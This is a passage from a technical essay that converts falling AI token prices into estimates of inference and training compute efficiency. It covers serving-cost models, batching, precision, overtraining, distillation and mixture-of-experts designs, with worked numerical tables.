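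The title of Rahman's analysis and the announcement of Epoch AI's hardware database both support dividing by 1.3. The announcement describes leading chips as becoming "30% more cost-effective" each year. The table shows how the choice of divisor affects the rates for undominated open-weight models. These rates already exclude most of the effect of falling markups.

| Assumption about hardware | Divide by | GPQA Diamond: factor per year | Mock AIME: factor per year |
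|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rent for the same chips | 1.00 | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Rahman's trend | 1.30 | 3.5× | 3.6× |
| Rahman's trend read as a 30% fall in cost | 1.43 | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Epoch AI's current trend | 1.49 | 3.1× | 3.1× |
| New chips in 2025 compared with 2024 | 1.91 | 2.4× | 2.5× |

The slip lowers the GPQA Diamond rate from 3.5× to 3.2× and happens to bring the result closer to the one from Epoch AI's current trend. An updated calculation should divide by 1.49 without also converting that number into a percentage fall in cost.

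Sampling error matters much more than the slip. Dividing the 90% interval for the GPQA Diamond rate by 1.3 gives 1.7× to 7.4× per year.

### Why cost does not follow the number of operations

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at the same time, so the slower process sets the pace. Erdil starts with the simplest case, a model that runs on one chip, uses all its parameters for every token and handles only short texts:

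- chip time per token = the larger of pN/(bB) and 2N/C

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and b is the batch size, the number of requests the chip serves together. B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and C is the chip's arithmetic speed in FLOP per second.

The term pN/(bB) is the time spent reading parameters. It shrinks as the batch grows because the chip reads each parameter once for the whole batch. The term 2N/C is the time spent on arithmetic, which every token needs separately. The two are equal when b = pC/(2B). An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit (two-byte) numbers and read 3.3×10¹² bytes per second, so the two terms are equal at a batch size of about 300.

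The table applies the formula to the invented model with 10 billion parameters, on an H100 that costs $2 an hour.

| Batch size | Reading time per token | Arithmetic time per token | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 ms | 0.02 ms | $3.37 |
| 10 | 0.61 ms | 0.02 ms | $0.34 |
| 60 | 0.10 ms | 0.02 ms | $0.056 |
| 300 | 0.02 ms | 0.02 ms | $0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 ms | 0.02 ms | $0.011 |

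The model uses 2×10¹⁰ FLOP per token in every row, yet the cost falls 300-fold. Increasing the batch size from 10 to 60 cuts the cost sixfold.

Real savings are smaller than the formula allows. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests reduced the cost by 2.6×, whereas the formula would allow up to 6×. One reason is that the chip must also read stored data about each user's text, work it cannot share across the batch.

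The cost of reading a prompt follows the number of operations fairly closely, but the cost of writing an answer often does not. The model has the whole prompt from the start, so the chip can process its tokens together. A prompt of 2,000 tokens works like a batch of 2,000, which makes arithmetic the main limit. The model has to write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit unless the batch is very large.

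Newer models often use a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces arithmetic more than memory reads and so should help most with processing prompts. This may help to explain why input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices in the 2025 LessWrong post by Gundlach and colleagues. Providers' pricing decisions could also have produced the difference.

### A serving cost worked out

Erdil's full model adds the stored data for each user's text and the time chips spend communicating with one another. It also assumes that customers will pay more for faster answers, so the best setup is not the cheapest one. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, with each parameter stored in 8 bits, this setup uses seven H100s and a batch of 136 requests, each receiving 107 tokens per second. The cost follows in three steps:

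1. The chips produce 136 × 107 = 14,552 tokens per second, or 52.4 million per hour.
2. Seven chips at $2 an hour cost $14 per hour.
3. Dividing $14 by 52.4 million tokens gives $0.27 per million tokens.

A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4×10¹¹ FLOP per token, so each chip does about 2.9×10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is 15% of an H100's peak for 8-bit arithmetic and 29% of its peak for 16-bit. At full utilisation, the arithmetic would cost $0.04 to $0.08 per million tokens. A host could therefore cut costs severalfold by improving utilisation, without reducing the number of operations per token.

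The same cost model gives $1.10 per million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, four times as much as for Llama 3 70B, although DeepSeek-V3 has only about half as many active parameters. The difference comes from DeepSeek-V3's much larger total size. In Erdil's approximation, a batch of b requests uses a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of a model's experts, where each token uses one expert in every s. If s is 32, a single request uses 3% of the experts, but a batch of 100 uses 96%, and the chips have to read all of those from memory. In this setup, DeepSeek-V3 also runs on 54 chips, which have to exchange data.

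The cost of running a single model can vary even more. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, a small installation can produce DeepSeek-R1's output for $9.41 per million tokens, but only by serving 100 users at six tokens per second each, which is slower than people read. The 96-chip cluster produces 2,787 tokens per second per chip and lowers the cost to $0.26 per million, a 36-fold difference with the same number of active parameters.

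### Serving techniques and their effect on operations

Speculative decoding can lower costs while increasing the number of operations. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts each token with a probability that depends on how likely it was under each model, and replaces the first token it rejects. Each possible output remains exactly as likely as if the large model had generated all the text itself.

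If the large model accepts each token with probability α, a draft of γ tokens yields an average of (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α) tokens. Erdil uses an α of 0.8, so a four-token draft yields 2.95. If Llama 3 8B drafts for Llama 3 70B, each model processes four tokens per round, which takes 4 × 2 × (70 + 8) billion = 6.2×10¹¹ FLOP. That is 2.1×10¹¹ per token produced, 50% more than the large model needs alone. But the chips read the large model's parameters once per round instead of once per token. In Erdil's model, speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster at the same cost per token, and a provider can trade some of that speed for a lower price.

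Caching reduces operations but adds memory reads. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) explains that providers store intermediate results for earlier tokens (the KV cache) to avoid recomputing them for each new token. For GPT-3 with 2,000 tokens, the cache takes 2 GB per request. With a batch of 256 requests, it reaches 512 GB, more than the 350 GB of the model. DeepSeek-V3 uses a version of attention that heavily compresses this cache. This quadruples the arithmetic for attention during generation, but it can still save money because the chips read much less data.

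Lower precision reduces cost without changing the number of operations. Storing parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the time needed to read them, and an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so both terms in Erdil's formula can fall by half. Dividing by Epoch AI's current hardware trend does not remove this saving, so it stays in the remainder and looks like better algorithms. That trend multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision has the same measured performance.

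Dividing the 4.6× annual price decline for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond by 1.49 leaves 3.1×. If hosts had also halved their costs that year by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the number of operations would have fallen by only 1.5×. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately include this kind of saving. In their 2025 post, they count lower precision and better scheduling as algorithmic progress, even though neither strictly reduces FLOP.

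Hardware can also improve in ways that peak arithmetic performance does not capture. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, global capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×. Epoch AI's new index of inference performance includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. If memory and communication are improving faster than arithmetic, dividing by a trend in peak performance removes too little of the hardware improvement. However, some of the gain may reach customers as faster output instead of lower prices. Erdil found that each new generation of Nvidia chips, up to the H100, made output about 25% faster at the same cost per token.

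The remaining 3× per year is therefore best described as a fall in hardware-adjusted cost. FLOP could have fallen more slowly or more quickly, because better batching and lower precision reduce cost more than FLOP, while a switch to mixture-of-experts models can do the opposite.

### What the energy measurements show

Energy use offers a way to check the estimate without prices. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 3.1× gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, after accounting for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as similar to their estimate of 3× per year, but the 3.1× gain covers the whole two-year period, which is equivalent to 1.76× per year.

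Saad-Falcon and colleagues studied models with at most 20 billion active parameters, which people can run on their own computers. For each year, they paired the best such model with the best local chip and divided the share of queries it answered successfully by its average power use. The table's last column shows the power implied by the other two figures.

| Year | Model and chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
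|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3× in two years. The researchers attribute 3.1× to better models, which is the increase in the success rate (71.3/23.2), and 1.7× to better hardware, which is the reduction in power (293/171). The 3.1× therefore doesn't measure how much less energy a fixed task needs, and it would be the same if the newer model had used ten times as many operations per query.

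Watts measure how fast a chip uses energy, so they also leave out time. The paper's other measure, accuracy per joule, includes time and rose 18×. The paper splits this into about 3× from models and 5.9× from hardware. The model's share again matches the rise in the success rate, so the whole reduction in energy per query seems to count as hardware progress, though some of it may have come from the models, which changed at the same time as the chips. One caption gives the period for this measure as 16 months instead of two years, which would make the model's share about 2.3× per year. That is still below 3× per year, and it isn't a rate for a fixed score.

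A better test would run old and new models on the same chip and compare the least energy each needs to reach the same success rate. Energy would still not measure the number of operations, because it also depends on numerical precision and batch size. In the same study, each step down in precision reduced energy use by 3× to 3.5×, and serving 64 queries at once gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as serving one.

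### Counting active parameters

A model's active parameter count gives a more direct estimate of inference FLOP. In their 2025 post, Gundlach and colleagues tracked the fewest active parameters of any model that reached a given MMLU-Pro score. They consider this a better measure than price of progress in strict FLOP terms. The trends for high and low scores differed greatly, so these results do not support a single annual rate either.

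They also tracked cost per parameter and found that it fell relatively little among high-scoring models, which suggests that most of the price decline at those scores came from using smaller models. But all the prices date from mid-2025, which weakens this evidence. If hosts had improved their batching or other software, the savings would have lowered the prices of old and new models alike, so they would not appear in the trend.

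Comparing the compute needed to finish a task also requires counting tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen2.5-72B, the older model it outperformed, uses 72 billion, so the newer model needs about 24× fewer FLOP per token. But it generated seven times as many tokens, so total compute fell by only about 3.4×, excluding attention and the compute used to process the questions.

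## From inference compute to training compute

The same advance usually lowers training compute more than it lowers inference compute. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, while producing one token takes about 2N. Suppose better methods let a developer reach the same performance with *a* times fewer parameters and *b* times fewer training tokens. Then:

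- training FLOP fall by a factor of a × b
- inference FLOP per token fall by a factor of a

Using less training data doesn't reduce inference compute, because a finished model takes the same compute to run however much text it trained on.

If an advance reduces parameters and data by the same factor, the inference gain is the square root of the training gain. A 3× gain in training efficiency reduces inference compute per token by 1.7×. The 6× estimate for frontier models becomes 2.4×, and the 16× estimate for catch-up progress becomes 4×.

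Existing models roughly follow this relation. Chinchilla scaling calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, so training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, and N grows with the square root of training compute. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) found that for language models published since 2012, the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute, though this varies a lot. This pattern describes what happens as developers build larger models, and it doesn't show that new methods reduce parameters and data equally.

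### When the gains are uneven

If a 3× gain comes entirely from needing fewer parameters, training and inference both improve by 3×. If it comes entirely from needing less data, training improves by 3× and inference doesn't improve.

In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, training compute is proportional to effective parameters times effective data, divided by the efficiency gains in each. The gains don't affect which combination of effective parameters and effective data needs the least compute to reach a given loss. After a gain in data efficiency alone, a developer who only wants to minimise training compute would therefore reach the same loss by keeping the model size the same and using less text.

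Their central estimates suggest that most of the progress was of this kind. Effective parameters grew at a yearly rate of 0.004/0.068 = 0.06, or 1.06× per year, and effective data at 0.036/0.040 = 0.90, or 2.5× per year. Training compute would then fall by 2.6× per year. Inference compute per token would fall by only 1.06× per year, compared with the 1.6× that the square-root rule predicts.

The split is much less certain than the total. Neither yearly rate is statistically significant, and when Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data, a higher rate for parameters went with a lower rate for data, so their data constrain the sum better than either rate. Patel and Han's experiments don't settle the split either. They found that better datasets saved more compute than better model designs, but a better dataset may let a smaller model reach the same score, which would reduce parameters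 as well as data.

The square-root rule is a reasonable default when nobody knows the split. A 3× gain in training efficiency should come with an inference gain between 1× and 3×, unless the developer also changes how much it overtrains the model.

### Trading training compute for cheaper inference

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more data than would minimise training compute. Training then takes more compute and inference takes less, with no change in performance and no advance in methods.

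Villalobos and Atkinson derived this trade-off from the Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. If both fitted exponents are rounded to 0.3, the terms A/N^α and B/D^β are equal at the point that minimises training compute. Making the model *s* times smaller multiplies the first term by s^0.3. To keep the loss the same, the second term has to shrink to 2 − s^0.3 times its old value, which requires (2 − s^0.3)^(−1/0.3) times as much data.

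| Model size | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| 1/3 | 5.2× | 1.7× |
| 1/5 | 25× | 5× |
| 1/6.5 | 106× | 16× |
| 1/8 | 810× | 100× |

Halving the model's size requires only 20% more training compute, but each further reduction requires a larger increase. When the model is about a tenth of its original size, the first term has doubled, and no amount of extra data can make up for that increase.

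Villalobos and Atkinson's own figures are slightly less favourable. They estimated that overtraining can reduce inference compute by about 5× in exchange for 16× more training compute. They treated the trade as efficient until a further 1% saving in inference compute required 6% more training compute. Overtraining to that point makes sense only if the developer expects to use at least six times as much compute serving the model as training it.

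Other techniques offer similar trades. Pruning, for example, removes the least important parameters and retrains what is left. In the largest image models that Villalobos and Atkinson considered, it reduced inference compute by about 10× for 5× more training compute. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to reduce either training or inference compute by about 10× while increasing the other by somewhat more than 10×. They thought combining techniques could save 100× to 1,000×, but that using more than two would add little because they interfere with each other.

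Overtraining can make inference efficiency improve faster than training efficiency for a few years. Suppose methods improve by 3× per year, split evenly between parameters and data, and a developer releases a model with the same performance each year using the same training compute. The first model is compute-optimal. A year later, better methods alone allow a model 1.7× smaller that takes a third of the compute to train. Using the remaining compute for overtraining allows the model to be another 4.1× smaller, so inference compute per token falls 7.1× in total. It falls 2.4× in the second year and 2.1× in the third, because further overtraining shrinks the model less each time, and the yearly reduction eventually approaches 1.7×. A price trend that covers the years when developers began to overtrain may therefore be steeper than one that starts later.

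### Scaling laws that include inference

Chinchilla scaling minimises training compute alone. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that the growing use of compute at inference pushes developers away from Chinchilla-optimal model sizes. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far developers should move from those sizes when a model can make several attempts at each problem.

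They fixed one budget for training and another for inference. With an inference budget C, a model with N parameters can make k = C/(2N) attempts. Their measure of success, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If the model is right with probability p each time, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A budget that covers one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model covers ten by a 7-billion-parameter model. If the large model is right half the time, the small one needs to be right only 6.7% of the time to do as well.

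One of their two formulas adds a term for the number of attempts to the scaling law:

- L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

A larger model can make fewer attempts, so the last term grows with N and favours smaller models. The researchers fitted both formulas to results from 106 models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on eight simple tasks. Both formulas put the optimum at far more than 20 training tokens per parameter. They then built heavily overtrained models, which outperformed the Chinchilla-optimal ones at the same inference budget. The overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on example answers, although they were harder to fine-tune.

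The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because Roberts and colleagues extrapolated their curves from models with fewer than a billion parameters to much larger training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Like cost-of-pass, pass@k is relevant only where somebody can check the answers easily.

### A comparison of two Llama models

Two of Meta's models had similar scores on MMLU and used nearly the same training compute, but differed greatly in size.

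| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | About 2 trillion | About 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 29 | 1,875 |
| Training FLOP | 8.4×10²³ | 7.2×10²³ |
| Inference FLOP per token | 1.4×10¹¹ | 1.6×10¹⁰ |
| MMLU score in Epoch AI's data | At least 68% | 71% |
| Price per million tokens | $0.76 (December 2023) | $0.10 (July 2024) |

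Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card gives the newer model's size and training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts Llama 2's training data at 1.8 trillion tokens instead of the usual figure of 2 trillion, which would lower its training compute to 7.6×10²³ FLOP, even closer to the newer model's. The newer model's MMLU score depends on the test method. Meta reports 69.4% for the instruction-tuned version with five worked examples in the prompt, and 73.0% when the model reasons step by step.

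Training compute fell by only 1.2×, while inference compute per token fell by 8.8× and the price by 7.6×. Other prices in Epoch AI's data support the view that the price followed model size. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took 7.5 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, yet it cost $0.72 per million tokens, slightly less than the older model. Llama 3.1 8B cost about a seventh as much on the same day. Cheaper hardware and lower markups would have lowered the price of a 70-billion-parameter model too, so they probably explain little of the fall from $0.76 to $0.10.

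Training methods improved greatly, although the nearly equal training compute doesn't show it. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, about 94 times the 20 that Chinchilla scaling recommends. The formula behind the overtraining table gives a rough estimate of how large a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter would have to be to match each model's performance.

| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Reduction |
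|---|---|---|---|
| Actual parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion | 8.8× |
| Compute-optimal parameters | 83 billion | 38 billion | 2.2× |
| Actual training FLOP | 8.4×10²³ | 7.2×10²³ | 1.2× |
| Compute-optimal training FLOP | 8.3×10²³ | 1.7×10²³ | 4.9× |

On these assumptions, better methods reduced the compute needed for training by 4.9× and the size of the model by the square root of that, 2.2×. Heavier overtraining reduced the size by another 4×. On a logarithmic scale, overtraining accounts for nearly two thirds of the fall in inference compute. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that the scaling law holds even with extreme overtraining, that 20 tokens per parameter remained the best ratio, and that equal MMLU scores mean equal loss. It also counts any gains from better post-training, for which Meta used over 25 million synthetic examples, as pretraining gains.

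Estimates of catch-up progress use the training compute that developers actually spent, so they understate how much training methods have improved if later models are more heavily overtrained than earlier ones. In this pair, the estimated gain would be 1.2× instead of 4.9×.

### Counting the teacher in distillation

Distillation can reduce the reported training compute without reducing the total compute behind a model. The student's training run may be small because a much larger model, the teacher, has already learned the material. *Distillation Scaling Laws* separates the cost into three parts, which with the usual approximations are:

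- student training: 6 × student parameters × student tokens
- teacher predictions: 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
- teacher training: 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

The second part arises because, in the kind of distillation the paper studies, the teacher processes the student's training text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position. The student learns to match these probabilities, which contain more information than the token that actually came next.

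Suppose a student model with 8 billion parameters is trained on 1 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The total training compute depends on which parts are counted.

| Parts counted | Total FLOP | Relative to student alone |
|---|---|---|
| Student training | 4.8×10²² | 1× |
| Student training and teacher predictions | 1.9×10²³ | 3.9× |
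| Student training and teacher training | 8.9×10²³ | 18.5× |
| All three | 1.0×10²⁴ | 21× |

The third row applies when a developer trains a teacher, stores its predictions, and reuses them for so many students that the compute needed to generate them is negligible per student. In this example, the student's own training is less than 5% of the full total.

The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that if a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always produces a better model of the same size for the same total compute. Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students. Even when the teacher already exists, ordinary training matches distillation once the student is trained with enough compute.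 A better teacher can also produce a worse student if it is too far ahead for the student to imitate.

Whether to count the teacher's training depends on what is being estimated. An estimate of what it would cost a company to match an existing model today can leave it out, since somebody has already paid for it. That estimate should still include the cost of the teacher's predictions, or the API charges if another company runs the teacher. An estimate of how much compute it would take to reach that performance for the first time should include the teacher's training, because a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from.

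When a cheap model is distilled from a larger one, catch-up estimates and cheapest-model prices both leave out the larger model's training. The distilled model's price needs to cover only the cost of running a small model, even if the original developer spent a great deal on the larger one. Falls in price and training compute then partly depend on that earlier spending, so neither shows how quickly the cost of reaching a new level of performance is falling.

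Some catch-up progress does not depend on a teacher model. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* describes a compute saving of more than 10× on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, without distillation or synthetic data. The comment compares families of models trained at several sizes, beginning with DeepMind's Gopher from 2021. HellaSwag is only one fairly easy benchmark, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the overall trend comes from distillation.

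Distillation probably can't shrink models indefinitely. Epoch AI's essay on inference costs suggests that below some number of parameters, models may be too small to do general tasks well, whichever model they are distilled from. If so, the price of a given level of performance should fall more slowly as models approach that size.

### Mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in both formulas is the number of active parameters. Reducing active parameters therefore lowers training and inference FLOP by the same factor, as long as the model needs no extra data. If a mixture-of-experts model performs as well as an ordinary model with twice as many active parameters trained on the same text, both kinds of compute fall by 2×. Under the square-root rule, inference compute would fall by only 1.4×.

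For DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model, using all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones would overstate both inference and training compute 18-fold. Using the total only for training compute would make the model look 18 times less efficient to train than it was. The total parameter count still affects the inference price through memory reads.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running GPQA Diamond on open-weight mixture-of-experts models and ordinary models. Mixture-of-experts models offered many of the best combinations of cost and accuracy at moderate and high costs, while ordinary models were cheaper at the lowest levels of accuracy. No ordinary model in their sample scored much above 60%. The researchers suggest that each expert may need to be a certain size to be useful, which would make the design a poor fit for small models. They also warn that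 the mixture-of-experts models tended to be newer and may have had better training data or post-training, so the design may not explain the difference.

### Reasoning and the shift towards inference

Reasoning shifts compute from training to inference, the opposite of overtraining. It changes the number of tokens per answer, so converting a training gain into the compute for a finished task requires multiplying the fall in active parameters by the fall in tokens per task.

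Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that a developer could usually cut training compute by about 10× by using 10× to 100× more inference compute. For problems whose answers are easy to check, such as programming tasks with automatic tests, they thought a 1,000× cut might be possible, but with up to a million times more inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar rule, that 10× more inference compute often helps as much as 3× to 10× more pretraining compute.

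Data from reasoning models suggest a more favourable trade between training and inference compute. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models in one band of training compute needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The article reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which it describes as consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson's range. But 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude.

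The comparison also counts tokens, whereas Villalobos and Atkinson's range is for compute. If model size scales with the square root of training compute, the smaller model needs 3.2× fewer FLOP per token, so its inference compute is only 4.5 times as high, below their range of 10× to 100×. The true figure could be quite different, because reasoning models from different developers may not follow the square-root rule.

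Epoch AI's essay discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason, needs a much larger increase in compute than inference does to produce the same gain. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Using 100× more inference compute raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100× more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000× more reinforcement learning. The essay agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000× figure. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on their compute axes, and better training methods have probably improved the returns since then.

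Some inference happens during training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, and the developer uses scores for those answers to adjust the model's parameters. Methods that make generation cheaper therefore make this stage of training cheaper too. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of inference scaling depend on whether developers use the extra compute to serve customers or to train better models. In the second case, the compute is a one-off cost, like pretraining, that can be spread across many later users.

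Extra training reduces total compute only if the model is used enough times. Suppose the two groups in MIRI's comparison were single models trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, each with 20 tokens per parameter. The smaller model would have 91 billion parameters and need 2.9×10¹⁷ FLOP to generate its 1.6 million tokens. The larger one would have 289 billion parameters and need 6.4×10¹⁶ FLOP to generate its 111,300. The larger model would save 2.3×10¹⁷ FLOP per run, so it would take about 40 million runs to offset its extra 9×10²⁴ FLOP of training.

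## Working the whole conversion through with numbers

GPQA Diamond has the most complete published data for the conversion. Epoch AI found that the token price of matching GPT-4 on this benchmark fell by 40× per year. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT published one rate for the price of running the same benchmark, another for open-weight models alone, and a third for open-weight models after correcting for hardware. Together, these rates range from 40× down to 3.2× per year, which is very close to the 3× per year for pretraining. But most of that drop comes from switching to different data, and only a small part from converting dollars to compute.

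### From 40× to 3×

The conversions from dollars to inference compute combine into one formula, in which every term is a factor per year:

- fall in inference compute per task = fall in token price ÷ (growth in tokens per task × fall in markup × gain in performance per dollar)

The formula leaves out utilisation, so the result is strictly a fall in hardware-adjusted cost. The table follows the published rates and compares the last rate with pretraining.

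| Rate | Factor per year | What changed from the row above | Logarithm of the change | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token price of matching GPT-4 | 40× | – | – | – |
| Task price, undominated models | 5.3× | Tokens to tasks, dates, models | 2.02 | 78% |
| Task price, undominated open-weight models | 4.6× | Markup | 0.14 | 6% |
| The same, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | Hardware | 0.36 | 14% |
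| Pretraining compute | 3.0× | Unexplained | 0.07 | 3% |

The natural logarithm of 40/3 is 2.59, and each share is the natural logarithm of that step's factor divided by 2.59. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Correcting the error in the hardware adjustment behind the published 3.2× gives 3.5×, which lowers the hardware share to 10% and raises the unexplained share to 6%.

The shares above are shares of the gap. Of the 5.3× annual fall in task price, markup accounts for 9%, hardware for 21%, and the remaining 3.2× for 70%.

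### What the first step contains

Only the markup and hardware steps convert dollars to compute, and together they account for about a fifth of the gap. The first step replaces token prices with task prices, but it also moves the data period from March 2023–December 2024 to April 2024–November 2025, adds reasoning models, and replaces the cheapest models at one score with a regression across many models and scores. No published figures separate the effects of these changes.

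Epoch AI checked the effect of token counts by using the counts from its own benchmark runs to estimate six trends in the cost of running a benchmark. These costs fell at similar rates to token prices. The largest difference was for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, where the benchmark cost fell by 200× per year and the token price by 400×. A twofold difference in the GPT-4 trend would lower its rate from 40× to 20× per year. On a logarithmic scale, that reduction is about a third of the first step. Token counts could have a larger effect in the MIT data, which include reasoning models.

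The dates may matter more at GPT-4's score. By April 2024, when the MIT data begin, the price of matching GPT-4 had already fallen 75-fold, to $0.50 per million tokens. That was three quarters of the total fall on a logarithmic scale. The price then fell another 4.2-fold, to $0.12 in December. That is a fall of about 8× per year if the period ends in December, or 5× if it ends in February 2025 with the rest of Epoch AI's data. The later start could explain most of the first step at this score. It wouldn't lower the rate for GPT-4o's score, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the price of matching it fell steeply after that.

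Applying the formula to Epoch AI's series avoids switching data. Dividing 40× per year by 1.15 for markup (the rate for 2024 and 2025) and by 1.3 for hardware leaves 27× per year, and a twofold correction for token counts would reduce that to 13×. Even with the larger correction of 2.5× from the AIME mathematics problems, the result would be 6× to 12×. The conversions alone therefore don't bring Epoch AI's price trend down to 3×.

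### A rerun that would separate the effects

Gundlach and colleagues published their dataset and code, so other researchers could split up much of the first step by changing one thing at a time:

1. Run the published code unchanged and confirm that it gives 5.3×.
2. Keep only models released by February 2025 and leave out reasoning models. For several score thresholds, select the models that set a new low token price, and fit a trend to those prices.
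3. Fit the trend again for the same models, using the price of running the benchmark. The difference from step 2 is the effect of tokens per task.
4. Add the reasoning models and select the cheapest models again by benchmark price.
5. Extend the data to November 2025.
6. Replace the cheapest models at each threshold with all undominated models, and use the original regression. This should give 5.3× again.

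The order of the changes would affect their shares. Token counts probably matter little until reasoning models enter the data and much more afterwards, so adding reasoning models first would give token counts a larger share. Averaging each change's effect over every possible order avoids this problem and gives the change's Shapley value. Ho and colleagues used this method to divide improvements in language models between extra compute and better algorithms. The four changes here (token counts, reasoning models, end date and selection method) have 24 possible orders, which take 16 fits to cover.

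The rerun could not measure the effect of starting in March 2023 without adding Epoch AI's older prices and token counts for models such as GPT-4 to the MIT data. It also would not reproduce Epoch AI's prices exactly, because the archived pages list only the lowest price from any host. Finally, the archive is incomplete, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that six-month gaps between recorded prices could distort their estimates. Such gaps would matter more in the short period that steps 2 to 4 cover.

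### Why the match at 3× is partly accidental

The 3.2× inference rate and the 3× training rate shouldn't match if training progress is the only cause. Under the square-root rule, a 3× gain in training efficiency lowers inference compute per token by only 1.7×. Dividing 3.2 by 1.7 leaves a factor of 1.9 that training efficiency doesn't explain. Likely sources include overtraining, distillation and better serving methods, such as larger batches and lower precision. Better post-training and shorter reasoning could also contribute.

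The factor of 1.9 depends on the rule assuming an equal split between parameters and data. If pretraining progress only reduced parameters, it would explain almost all of the 3.2×, leaving a factor of 1.1. If it only reduced data, it would explain none of the 3.2×. The central estimates from Ho and colleagues are close to the second case and leave a factor of 3.0, although their evidence doesn't establish the split.

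*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also argues that the similar rates have different causes, and proposes that the inference gain comes mainly from distillation. As the best models improve, developers can distil them into small models that reach scores that once required larger ones.

A reader objected that distillation produces a one-time gain, because once developers distil all their small models, those models should improve only as fast as the large ones they learn from. The essay's author replied with a hypothetical case in which one developer distils an older Claude model into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a newer, better Claude model into one with 40 billion. If the two small models score the same, the second needs 2.5× less compute per token, even though the distillation method hasn't changed.

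The reply shows how distillation could keep lowering prices, but not that it is the main cause. To explain more than half of a 3.2× gain on a logarithmic scale, distillation would have to contribute at least 1.8× per year. Under the equal split, that is nearly all of the 1.9×, leaving almost nothing for overtraining and better serving methods. Distillation is more plausible as the main cause if pretraining progress has mostly reduced the amount of data needed.

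### How catch-up progress reverses the gap

The gap reverses if we use catch-up progress as the training estimate. The median estimate of catch-up progress is 16× per year and the weighted mean is nearly 60×, which are 5 and 19 times the 3.2× rate for inference. Under the square-root rule, they correspond to inference gains of 4× and 7.7× per year. These are still 1.2 and 2.4 times the measured rate, so the slow improvement in inference would need explaining.

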